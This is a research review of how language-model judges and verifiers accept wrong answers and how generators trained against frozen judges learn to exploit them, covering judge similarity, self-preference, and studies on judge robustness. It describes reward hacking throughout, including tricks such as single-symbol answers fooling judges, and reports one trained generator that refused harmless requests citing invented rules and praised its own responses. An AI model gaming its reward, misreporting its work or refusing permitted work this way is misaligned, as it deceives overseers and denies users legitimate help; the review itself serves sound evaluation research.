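Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both solvers and verifiers, which gives 225 pairs. They drew 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in reasoning about text from 12 benchmarks. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before judging the solver's answer correct or incorrect.

Every model answered every problem 64 times. A model's share of correct answers measures its ability, both as a generator and as a judge. The study's term for this share is "pass rate", but "solve rate" is clearer because the share does not depend on a judge's approval. A problem's average solve rate across all 15 models measures how easy it is.

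The judges graded eight of the 64 answers, four correct and four incorrect where possible. To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues calculated false-positive rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator and repeated the draw eight times. A strong generator therefore can't look more convincing just because it fails on different problems, and the number of errors it makes does not affect the result.

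For nearly every judge, the false-positive rate rose with the generator's ability. For Qwen2.5-72B, the earlier example, it rose from 32% to 83%. The acceptance rate for correct answers mostly started above 70% and rose only slightly. GPT-4.1-mini checked the wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer of these problems in those from stronger generators.

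Labelling errors could account for some of this increase. If a generator is nearly always right, a larger share of its apparent errors will be correct answers with faulty gold labels, and a judge that accepts them has made no mistake. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent errors with several answer-matching programs and two language models, which should have removed many such cases. A difference of 51 percentage points is also hard to explain by labelling errors alone.

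Judges accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but their false-positive rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Many judges solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on a hard problem a judge may reject a correct answer because its own is wrong. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems. Unlike the other judges, two models trained for long reasoning also caught more errors on easier problems, but they too had more trouble with errors from strong generators.

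Better solvers were generally better judges, but how much better depended on difficulty. The next table gives examples from the maths problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers that a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

| Average solve rate of all models | Solve rates of two judges | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **20–30% (hard)** | About 40% and 60% | About 0.70 for both |
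| **40–50% (medium)** | About 50% and 80% | About 0.70 and 0.75 |
| **90–100% (easy)** | Both near 100% | About 0.10 apart |

On medium problems, solving and judging ability rose together almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Even the best judges often could not solve the hard problems. Nearly all judges could solve the easy ones, so their solve rates did not indicate which of them would notice a subtle error.

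Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a filter, discarding every answer it rejected. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, filtering cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the stronger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, a 75.7% reduction. The smaller model gained more because the judge caught more of its errors. The reduction was smaller over whole subject areas, where filtering closed 30–50% of the gap for most pairs of weaker and stronger generators.

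Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the judge made the least difference when the generator was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard. In those cases, neither judge improved accuracy by much more than 10 percentage points. The benefit of a better judge therefore depended on the generator, which is an interaction when measured in percentage points. This interaction isn't evidence of an effect specific to particular pairs of models, because any two judges will give similar results when neither can detect the errors.

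### Verifier gain across model families

Most evidence about particular pairs comes from the larger grid. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks, including maths, Sudoku, logic puzzles and factual questions. A family is a series such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, with the base (pretrained-only) versions counted as separate families. The main comparison of judges covers the 21 models trained beyond pretraining.

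Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by *verifier gain*, which is the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

precision = accuracy × (1 − FNR) / (accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR)

Suppose again that a generator is right 60% of the time and that its judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 54 correct and 12 wrong ones pass, so precision is 82% and the gain is 22 points. If the judge accepted half of the wrong answers, the gain would fall to 13 points. If the judge kept its original error rates but the generator were right 90% of the time, the gain would be only 6 points, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean a worse judge.

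The measure is meant to predict what happens when a system keeps drawing answers until the judge accepts one. Over 144 pairs, it correlated with the improvement Lu and colleagues measured, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three. It can still overstate the improvement. If a generator always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest, the formula would give a gain of 25 points with the same judge. The real gain would be zero, because repeated attempts at the unsolvable problems would only produce wrong answers until one passed.

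Lu and colleagues compared models judging their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Gains were smallest for self-judging and potentially largest across families. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own answers. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

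One reason may be that a model tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own. Lu and colleagues converted solutions from 12 of the models into numerical vectors and measured how similar they were for each pair of models. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's, both within and across model families. Verifier gain clearly fell as similarity rose only when the two models came from different families.

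Strong models may also have already caught their easier mistakes while solving the problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses an error when it first checks its work is likely to miss it again, while an unrelated judge might still notice it. Further training had a similar effect in the two Qwen families that the researchers could compare with their base versions. The trained models solved more problems and were more useful judges of other families, but accepted more of their own wrong answers.

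Neither explanation is needed for part of the pattern. When models judge themselves, a stronger judge is also a stronger generator, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' errors are harder for almost any judge to catch. Comparisons within a family have the same problem, because the other models in a Qwen3 judge's family are also mostly strong solvers. A rising false-positive rate in these two settings could therefore come entirely from the generator's main effect rather than from the pairing.

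A second similarity test in the paper answers most of this objection. It measures how probable each generator's text is under each judge, then subtracts that generator's average over all judges. The result shows which judges assign the text an unusually high probability, so a generator that fools every judge can't easily create the correlation by itself. Higher relative probability still went with more false positives, both within families (slope 0.238) and across them (0.459). As relative probability rose, gains fell across families (slope −0.183) but rose very slightly within them (0.043).

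This is the best evidence from either grid for an interaction between generator and judge. But the test does not subtract each judge's average, so some of the correlation may come from judges that assign high probability to most text and are also lenient towards all generators. Calculating the percentage of variation due to the interaction would require a full two-way decomposition, which the paper does not include.

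### Shared mistakes

A judge can favour models similar to itself without preferring their style. On the hardest text problems used by Zhou and colleagues, some judges did worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the judge picks a wrong one, it will reject every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, it will have picked the same option as the judge half the time by chance, and the judge will accept that answer. If similar models tend to choose the same wrong option, the judge will accept wrong answers from them more often.

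*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on the other, against 13%. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture added about 8, with other characteristics held constant. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

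Kim and colleagues then replaced the answer key with one model's answers. Like any judge that ignores the submitted reasoning, this simulated judge accepts an error only when it has made the same one. It still overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions it had failed. By a rough calculation, if the judge fails half the questions that a generator gets wrong, an extra 15 points of agreement from being in the same family would raise the judge's false-positive rate by 7 or 8 points.

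Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same effect in judges that do read the answers. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The models also took the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers a measure of accuracy and of similarity. Their similarity score is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

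where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than their accuracy would predict. Observed agreement takes into account which wrong option each model prefers and how strongly.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between marks and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

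That control separates favouritism from quality only as far as multiple-choice accuracy reflects the quality of the free-text answers. The marks also pool all accepted answers, so a high mark may mean that the judge accepted more wrong answers or rejected fewer correct ones. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to a judge without reducing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do.

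In a later reply, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how much of the similarity is real, because two independent models will seem to err together if both fail the hard questions and pass the easy ones. They reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that both earlier studies had used, using a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

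However, the difficulty estimates come from the same models whose similarity is in question. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models no longer seemed correlated, because any question they all failed counted as hard. Adding models from other companies brought the correlation back. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of independence can explain any pattern of agreement, so the result always depends on what the analyst chooses to treat as normal.

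If nearly every model makes the same mistake on a hard question, the resulting false positive is attributable to the question, not to an interaction between generator and judge. Question difficulty is less of a problem for the marks that Goel and colleagues collected, because all 39 models faced the same questions and difficulty doesn't readily explain why a judge favours one of two equally accurate models.

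Shared errors are a problem for anyone combining several judges, whatever causes them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, the panel is equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored this correlation.

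### Self-preference and ordinary error

Research on *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with gold answers to separate the two cases. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, with author names hidden and each pair shown in both orders. When only one of the two answers was correct, nearly 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself on the MATH500 benchmark went to a correct answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong.

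Even the 86% doesn't establish a preference for its own work. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, and might prefer the same mistake from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's losing answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same opponent. The difference between the judge's votes for the two losing answers is the part that depends on authorship. They applied this control to four earlier experiments, recording the probability of each vote. Some of the results show how much it matters:

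| Judge and task | Average vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge questions | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

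The smallest Qwen model voted almost at random, regardless of who had written the answer. Averaged over all the experiments, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also appeared with the replacement answers. In crossed-grid terms, most of the effect comes from the judge and the question, and only about a tenth comes from the judge evaluating its own answers.

That tenth is unevenly spread. On the knowledge questions, the excess rose steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge, from 3 points to 19, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models are worse at catching their own errors. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on only 20 questions, because the model made so few mistakes. The control can also hide a judge's preference for its own model family. If the replacement answer comes from a model closely related to the judge, the subtraction removes that preference along with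 the judge's ordinary errors.

Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before the verdict. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this, and the Qwen judges often became more biased.

Separating self-preference from family preference requires choosing a comparison group. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the rate at which a judge overrates its own answers by the rate at which it overrates those of unrelated models, excluding other models in the judge's family. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression with separate terms for a judge's own answers and those of its family, and adjusts for differences in quality. That adjustment is harder when no answer is objectively right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts trusted judgments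 from the scores a judge gives itself, which corrects for the real quality of the answers but not for the ordinary errors that Roytburg and colleagues identified.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) does not need a gold score for every answer. Its judges form a fully crossed panel and never score their own answers, so any overlap is between families. In pairwise comparisons, one family's win is another's loss, which distorts the estimate for each family. The paper shows how to correct this distortion.

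Authorship labels can also change a judge's scores. Using a task with no correct answer, Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) found no self-preference when authorship was hidden. A choice scored higher when labelled as the judge's own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Such labels can't explain the family effect in the grid from Lu and colleagues, whose judges saw answers labelled only "Student's Answer".

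Detailed marking criteria may reduce favouritism. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the model 5.6 Luna scored answers from Claude Sonnet 5 slightly above its own (0.886 against 0.874), and Sonnet's average scores for the two models differed by 0.003. The experiment used one model per family, so it cannot distinguish self-preference from family preference, but it found little sign of either.

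### Leniency before optimization

No generator in these grids was rewarded for a judge's approval, so the false positives are ordinary mistakes that happened to look right. The grids therefore measure a judge's baseline leniency, not its susceptibility to exploitation. The two can differ. In the training runs of *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge that was stricter at first became the more lenient one after the generators were trained.

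*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes a similar contrast for inputs designed to fool judges. One judge accepted about a third of ordinary wrong maths answers, while some large judges accepted well over half of wrong answers that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Such answers contain no reasoning that could resemble the judge's own, so there is little reason to expect a judge from another family to be harder to fool. Researchers test separately whether errors optimized against one judge also fool others, by having other judges re-score the same answers.

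Training can also change the generator's style and typical mistakes, so a similarity score measured before training may no longer describe the pair. The cross-family advantage that Lu and colleagues found is a good reason to choose an unrelated judge for filtering existing answers, but developers can't infer from it how long that judge would remain reliable as a training reward.

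## Training generators against frozen judges

Researchers have to train generators against a judge to find out how long it stays reliable as a reward. Because the judge is frozen, any change in its error rates must come from changes in the answers it grades. The judge's verdict is the generator's only reward, and every few steps the researchers check the accepted answers against the gold label.

Several of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator writes several answers to each problem, usually eight, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, whether or not they are correct.

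Because of this arithmetic, problem difficulty also matters. If the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer's adjusted reward is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of them gets about 0.5. Lyu and colleagues trained their seeded generators on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In twelve pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the generator exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. If a study tested one judge on hard problems and another on easy ones, researchers could mistake this effect for a difference between the judges.

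### Twelve generator–judge pairs

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. Before this training, both learned the answer format from 2,000 worked solutions and could then solve 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward rose with the judge's preference for "Yes".

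Both generators trained against the four judges in the grid discussed earlier. Wang later trained the smaller generator against three more judges (Llama-8B, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B) and the larger one against Qwen3-0.6B. That makes 12 generator-judge pairs, with two to four runs each and 42 runs in all. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps.

Wang derives two measures from the fooled fraction, which is 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. *Onset* is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches a set level in two consecutive five-step windows, and measures how fast exploitation develops. *Plateau* is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and measures how far it goes.

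A judge can do well on how long it takes to be fooled half the time but badly on how often it is fooled at the plateau, or the reverse. The smaller generator took about 39 steps to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5 with the Llama-3B judge and 26 with Qwen-3B, but the plateaus were almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.82. "Plateau" here refers to a fixed window and doesn't imply that the fraction had levelled off, since with the Llama judge it kept rising after step 150.

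### Speed and the capability gap

Before training any generator against the Qwen-3B judge, Wang chose two comparisons to test the gap account against the judge account. Each compares a pair of models in which the judge has a larger lead over the generator with a pair in which the lead is smaller.

| Comparison | Generator and judge | Capability gap | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
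| **First** | 0.5B with Qwen-3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| | 1.5B with Qwen-7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| **Second** | 0.5B with Qwen-1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| | 1.5B with Qwen-3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the generator exploited the judge with the larger lead sooner and to a greater extent. In the first, exploitation came 3.5 times sooner. If the size of the lead determined how soon exploitation occurred, it should have come no sooner with that judge than with the other.

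That ratio is somewhat fragile, because the threshold of 0.5 is just above the level at which the fooled fraction settled with the 7B judge. Small fluctuations could determine when a run crossed the threshold, or whether it crossed at all. With a threshold of 0.3, which Wang added later, the ratio is 2.6. Measuring by how far the generator's outputs had moved from their starting distribution, instead of by training steps, gives a ratio of 2.3, although only two of the four runs with the 7B judge recorded the data needed for this calculation.

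Each comparison changes both the generator and the judge, so the result does not isolate the judge's effect. But greater generator ability cannot explain the result, since exploitation came sooner in the pairs with the weaker generator. The result also rules out the explanation that exploitation depends on the gap between the two models' skills, if both skills carry equal weight. An explanation that gave the judge's skill much more weight would still fit the result, but in practice it would be hard to distinguish from one based on the judge's skill alone.

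Wang measures the judge's skill by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The generator's skill is its accuracy. Wang converts both measures to logits and takes the difference as the gap. The same judge had a lower AUC on the larger generator's answers in all four cases, so this measure of judge skill depends partly on the generator. A judge's own accuracy on the problems might have been a cleaner measure, but Wang recorded it for only two of the judges.

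In a two-way decomposition of the onsets, like the earlier one for plateaus, the judge again accounts for most of the variation. This is also a new calculation, using the logarithm of the onset in the eight pairs of the original grid. At the 0.3 threshold, the judge accounts for 85% of the variation, the generator for 7%, and interaction plus noise for 8%. At 0.5, the judge's share is 91% and the generator's is close to zero. The larger generator was about a quarter slower on average at 0.3 and slightly faster at 0.5, so generator size had no consistent effect. As before, the shares depend on which models are in the grid.

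Across all 12 pairs the evidence is weaker. Onset has a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judge's AUC and 0.15 with the gap, but both 95% intervals include zero. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.00 to 0.91, so Wang concludes that 12 pairs cannot formally separate the two accounts. This was almost unavoidable with only two generators, because the gap is then the judge's AUC on the logit scale minus one of two constants. AUC and gap therefore give the same ranking for the seven judges that faced the smaller generator. It would help to add a third and fourth generator rather than test more judges with the smaller one.

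The results from Lyu and colleagues suggest why the generator had so little effect on speed in these runs. The rate at which the generator produced a trick, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it, identified which trick took hold first and also predicted how long it took. A trick with twice the product took hold in about half the time. In their main runs, a trick took hold after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Generators rarely answer with a lone bracket, so for tricks like this the generator's production rate matters a great deal.

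Wrong maths solutions, by contrast, are common from the first training step. Wang classified 220 wrong answers that the judges had accepted, 20 from each of 11 pairs. In 127 the method was wrong, in 54 the first error was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 the generator had misread a quantity, for example by treating 4 feet 6 inches as 4.6 feet. None was a meaningless string. If both generators often make such mistakes, the speed of exploitation will depend mainly on how readily the judge accepts them.

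### Depth and the judge's accuracy

In four runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded one trick that the generator produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. The trick the generator produced more often spread first every time, but in three runs the other had replaced it by step 300. Once nearly all answers in a group use the same trick, those answers no longer score above the group's average, and only a trick that the judge accepts more often can still spread. The generator's habits can thus determine which trick spreads first, and the judge's error rates can determine which one eventually dominates.

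Depth also followed the judge more clearly than speed did in Wang's experiment. The table shows all seven judges that faced the 0.5B generator.

| Judge | AUC before training | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
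| OLMo-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |

Over the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau is −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between gap and plateau is −0.30, and its interval includes zero. These correlations are the study's best support for the judge account, but the difference between them is again too uncertain to settle the question. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent even though many share a model.

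The larger judge in each family was harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict how hard a judge was to fool across families. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC ranks those three correctly, but it cannot explain why Llama-8B did better than Qwen-3B, since their AUCs were almost identical.

In the grids without training, judges tended to accept more mistakes from models that resembled them, but here the most resistant judge, Qwen-7B, came from the generators' own family. Similarity between judge and generator therefore does not explain in any simple way why some judges resisted better than others. Because both generators were Qwen2.5 models, any effect of matching families would appear in this grid as a difference between judges, and the experiment cannot show whether Qwen-7B would resist other generators equally well.

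The generators seem to have adapted to particular judges. Under the Llama-3B judge, the larger generator stopped marking its final answer in the format it had learned and began to write "The answer is", a common Llama phrasing. In one run with that judge, wrong answers passed more often in the new format (fooled fraction 0.95) than in the old one (0.81). Although the judge was frozen, the generator's final style depended partly on the judge it was paired with.

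Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC by comparing eight candidates on the first eight pairs. Wang selected the "calibration slope", which measures how steeply an answer's chance of being correct rises with the judge's raw score. Its correlation with the plateau was 0.95, against 0.76 for AUC. As a blind test, Wang fixed the formula and then trained the 0.5B generator against Llama-8B, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B.

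The new measure did worse than the old one, AUC. It ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, with an average error of 0.188, while AUC ranked all three correctly, with an average error of 0.095. But a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six, so the test was inconclusive. It does show the danger of choosing among many predictors using eight data points.

The gap account is mainly a claim about judges that are weaker than their generators, and only one of the 12 pairs comes close to testing it. The judge in that pair, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.39 times as many parameters as the 1.5B generator but solved nearly as many of the held-out problems (58.5% against 61%). Wang compared it with Qwen2.5-1.5B as a judge for the same generator. The small judge's fooled fraction reached 0.3 at about the same time (18 steps against 17) and 0.5 somewhat later (30 against 21).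 Both judges' fooled fractions plateaued close to 1, which left almost no room for the small judge to do worse. The two judges also came from different model families and used different prompt templates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case Kenton and colleagues studied. They found faster hacking when they weakened a judge that was already less capable than its generator.

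### A control with the gold label as reward

Average accuracy on the held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairs, and it often fell with weaker judges. The 0.5B generator's accuracy dropped from 33% to 2% with OLMo-1B as the judge. Small models may learn little in so short a run under any reward, so the judges may not be the cause of the lack of progress.

Wang therefore repeated the training with the gold label as the reward, using two runs per generator. After 150 steps, the larger generator's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The larger generator's lack of improvement when trained against the judges can thus be attributed to their rewards, but for the smaller one, the training recipe itself may have been too weak.

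The control also helps to interpret the rise in training accuracy, meaning accuracy on the answers that the generators wrote during training. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. These answers were random samples, which were at first much less accurate than the generator's most probable answers. In the four pairs that Wang examined at step 50, the samples had mostly become more like the most probable answers, whose accuracy had barely changed. The same thing happened under the gold reward. Someone who looked only at training accuracy would have concluded that the generator was getting better at mathematics even when its judge was badly fooled.

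The published results do not show how often the judges would have accepted wrong answers from the generators trained on gold labels. If wrong answers become more convincing whenever a generator's samples become more uniform, some of the rise in the false-positive rate would have happened even without training against the judge. Zhou's control run, in which the judge's pass rate no longer diverged from accuracy, suggests that this part is small, but the run used a different set-up.

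### Larger judges and larger generators

The idea that the judge matters more than the generator goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and optimized generators against these smaller models.

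As training progressed, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The coefficient α reflects the initial benefit of training, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors erode it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. With the generator and the amount of judge training data held constant, α hardly depended on the judge's size, while β fell steadily as judges grew. Larger judges therefore allowed more optimization before quality declined.

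To test the generator's role, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small judge. The larger generator started out better and gained less. But the gold score peaked at almost the same d for both, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. They repeated the comparison with a much larger judge, making a two-by-two crossed design, and got similar results. The generator's size made little difference to over-optimization under either judge.

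Judge size was probably a proxy for error on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same held-out error would be equally robust, whatever mix of size and training data produced it, and they found weak evidence for this. They also noted that their test was limited because it used only two generator sizes. They did not think their models were capable enough to actively manipulate a judge, and they warned that the trends might break down for models that were.

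*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers more sizes on a different task, writing short stories. Its gold standard is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. The study pairs a 4B generator with judges of five sizes, and a 4B judge with generators of four sizes, for eight combinations instead of the 20 in a full grid. Since no combination varies both models from 4B, the study cannot show whether a larger judge helps some generators more than others.

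The outcome is an Elo rating, a scale based on pairwise comparisons in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. When the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, doubling the generator's size adds 176 points in a fitted model, and doubling the judge's size adds 136. When the judge reasons first, the figures are 119 and 116. These estimates don't support the finding that the judge's size matters most, which Wang attributes to an earlier version of the study. They also don't show that generators contribute more to exploitation, since a larger model may simply write better stories.

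The decline after the peak is a more direct sign of exploitation. On average, generators trained with judges that answered immediately fell 60 points from their peak by the end of training, and those trained with judges that reasoned first fell 130. In one run with a reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the generator rose by about 160 points between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell by about 300.

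This is hard to explain with a simple judge account. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size when tested on existing stories, but in seven of the eight combinations, the judge that answered immediately produced the generator with the higher peak. Within one judge's training, a version that agreed with the gold standard 79% of the time produced a better generator than a later version that agreed 82% of the time. The verifier that Huang and colleagues improved showed the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. Wang's AUC may have been a better predictor partly because it came from the generator's own starting answers, which are closer to what the judge reads in training.

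The comparison between reasoning judges and immediate-answer judges depends on a gold-standard model which, like the immediate-answer judges, responds without reasoning and may share their preferences. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the immediate-answer side in 42, or about half. High gold ratings also did not guarantee variety. In one combination, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line.

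### Exploits that fool the gold standard

A model used as a gold standard can also be vulnerable to the exploit it is meant to reveal. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard for general requests. They trained Qwen3 judges of several sizes to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score directly, while others learned from examples of the gold model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each type of judge then provided the reward for training three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

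With the direct-scoring judges, every generator eventually earned high scores from its judge and poor ones from the gold model. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the decline in gold-model scores and allowed a higher peak, but no judge size prevented exploitation. Since the generators and the training data were the same, the delay can be attributed to the judge.

With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising instead, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. By the usual criterion, using these judges had solved the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one generator, Llama-3.1-8B, they found it refusing harmless requests, citing invented rules that forbade them, and adding praise for its own response. The gold model rewarded this, and so did GPT-4.1 on a separate creative-writing benchmark, where it preferred the generator's outputs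 to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

In this case the difference between the judge's score and the gold score would have indicated almost no exploitation, because both models made the same error. Only inspecting the outputs revealed the exploitation.

Reasoning alone did not produce this result. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without examples of the gold model's reasoning. The 4B version agreed with the gold model almost as closely as the one trained with those examples (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but generators trained against it again earned high judge scores while their gold scores fell. Judges that learn from the gold model's reasoning may inherit its blind spots, so an exploit found against the judge also works on the gold model. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

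The generator also mattered. The two Qwen generators trained with the same kind of judge did much worse on the outside benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. An 8B generator fooled two much more capable models, which is hard to explain by a gap in general ability. But it had learned the exploit against a judge with only 4 billion parameters.

### Changing only the tests

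The clearest way to attribute an effect to the judge is to change only the judge. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) did this for code, where the judge is a set of automatic tests. The experiment used 250 programming tasks from a public benchmark, each with about three original tests and about 100 extra tests already written by another project. Zhang trained a 1.5B model for 400 steps with the original tests as the reward, and again with only the extra tests. Both versions used the same tasks, settings and five random seeds, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

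The original tests were clearly too lenient: they gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests. But on tasks outside the training set, the model trained with the stricter tests was better by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75, which is within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. The original tests inflated the training score without measurably harming the model's ability.

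The weak tests did not lead to growing exploitation. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of all rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and found that they already contained most of the characteristic errors that the weak tests let through. These programs are therefore better described as false positives that training kept rewarding than as exploits that the generator learned.

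A check before training could predict which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80. On tasks flagged as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. Two generators from other model families showed the same pattern, with differences of 46 and 34 percentage points. Since the same kinds of leaks appeared with all three generators, most of the variation between tasks probably comes from the tests.

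The extra tests were an imperfect gold label. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first generator and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The conclusion about growth is also limited to small models and short tasks. When Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps, neither of the two generators tested showed an increase, though a moderate rise could have gone undetected in one of them.

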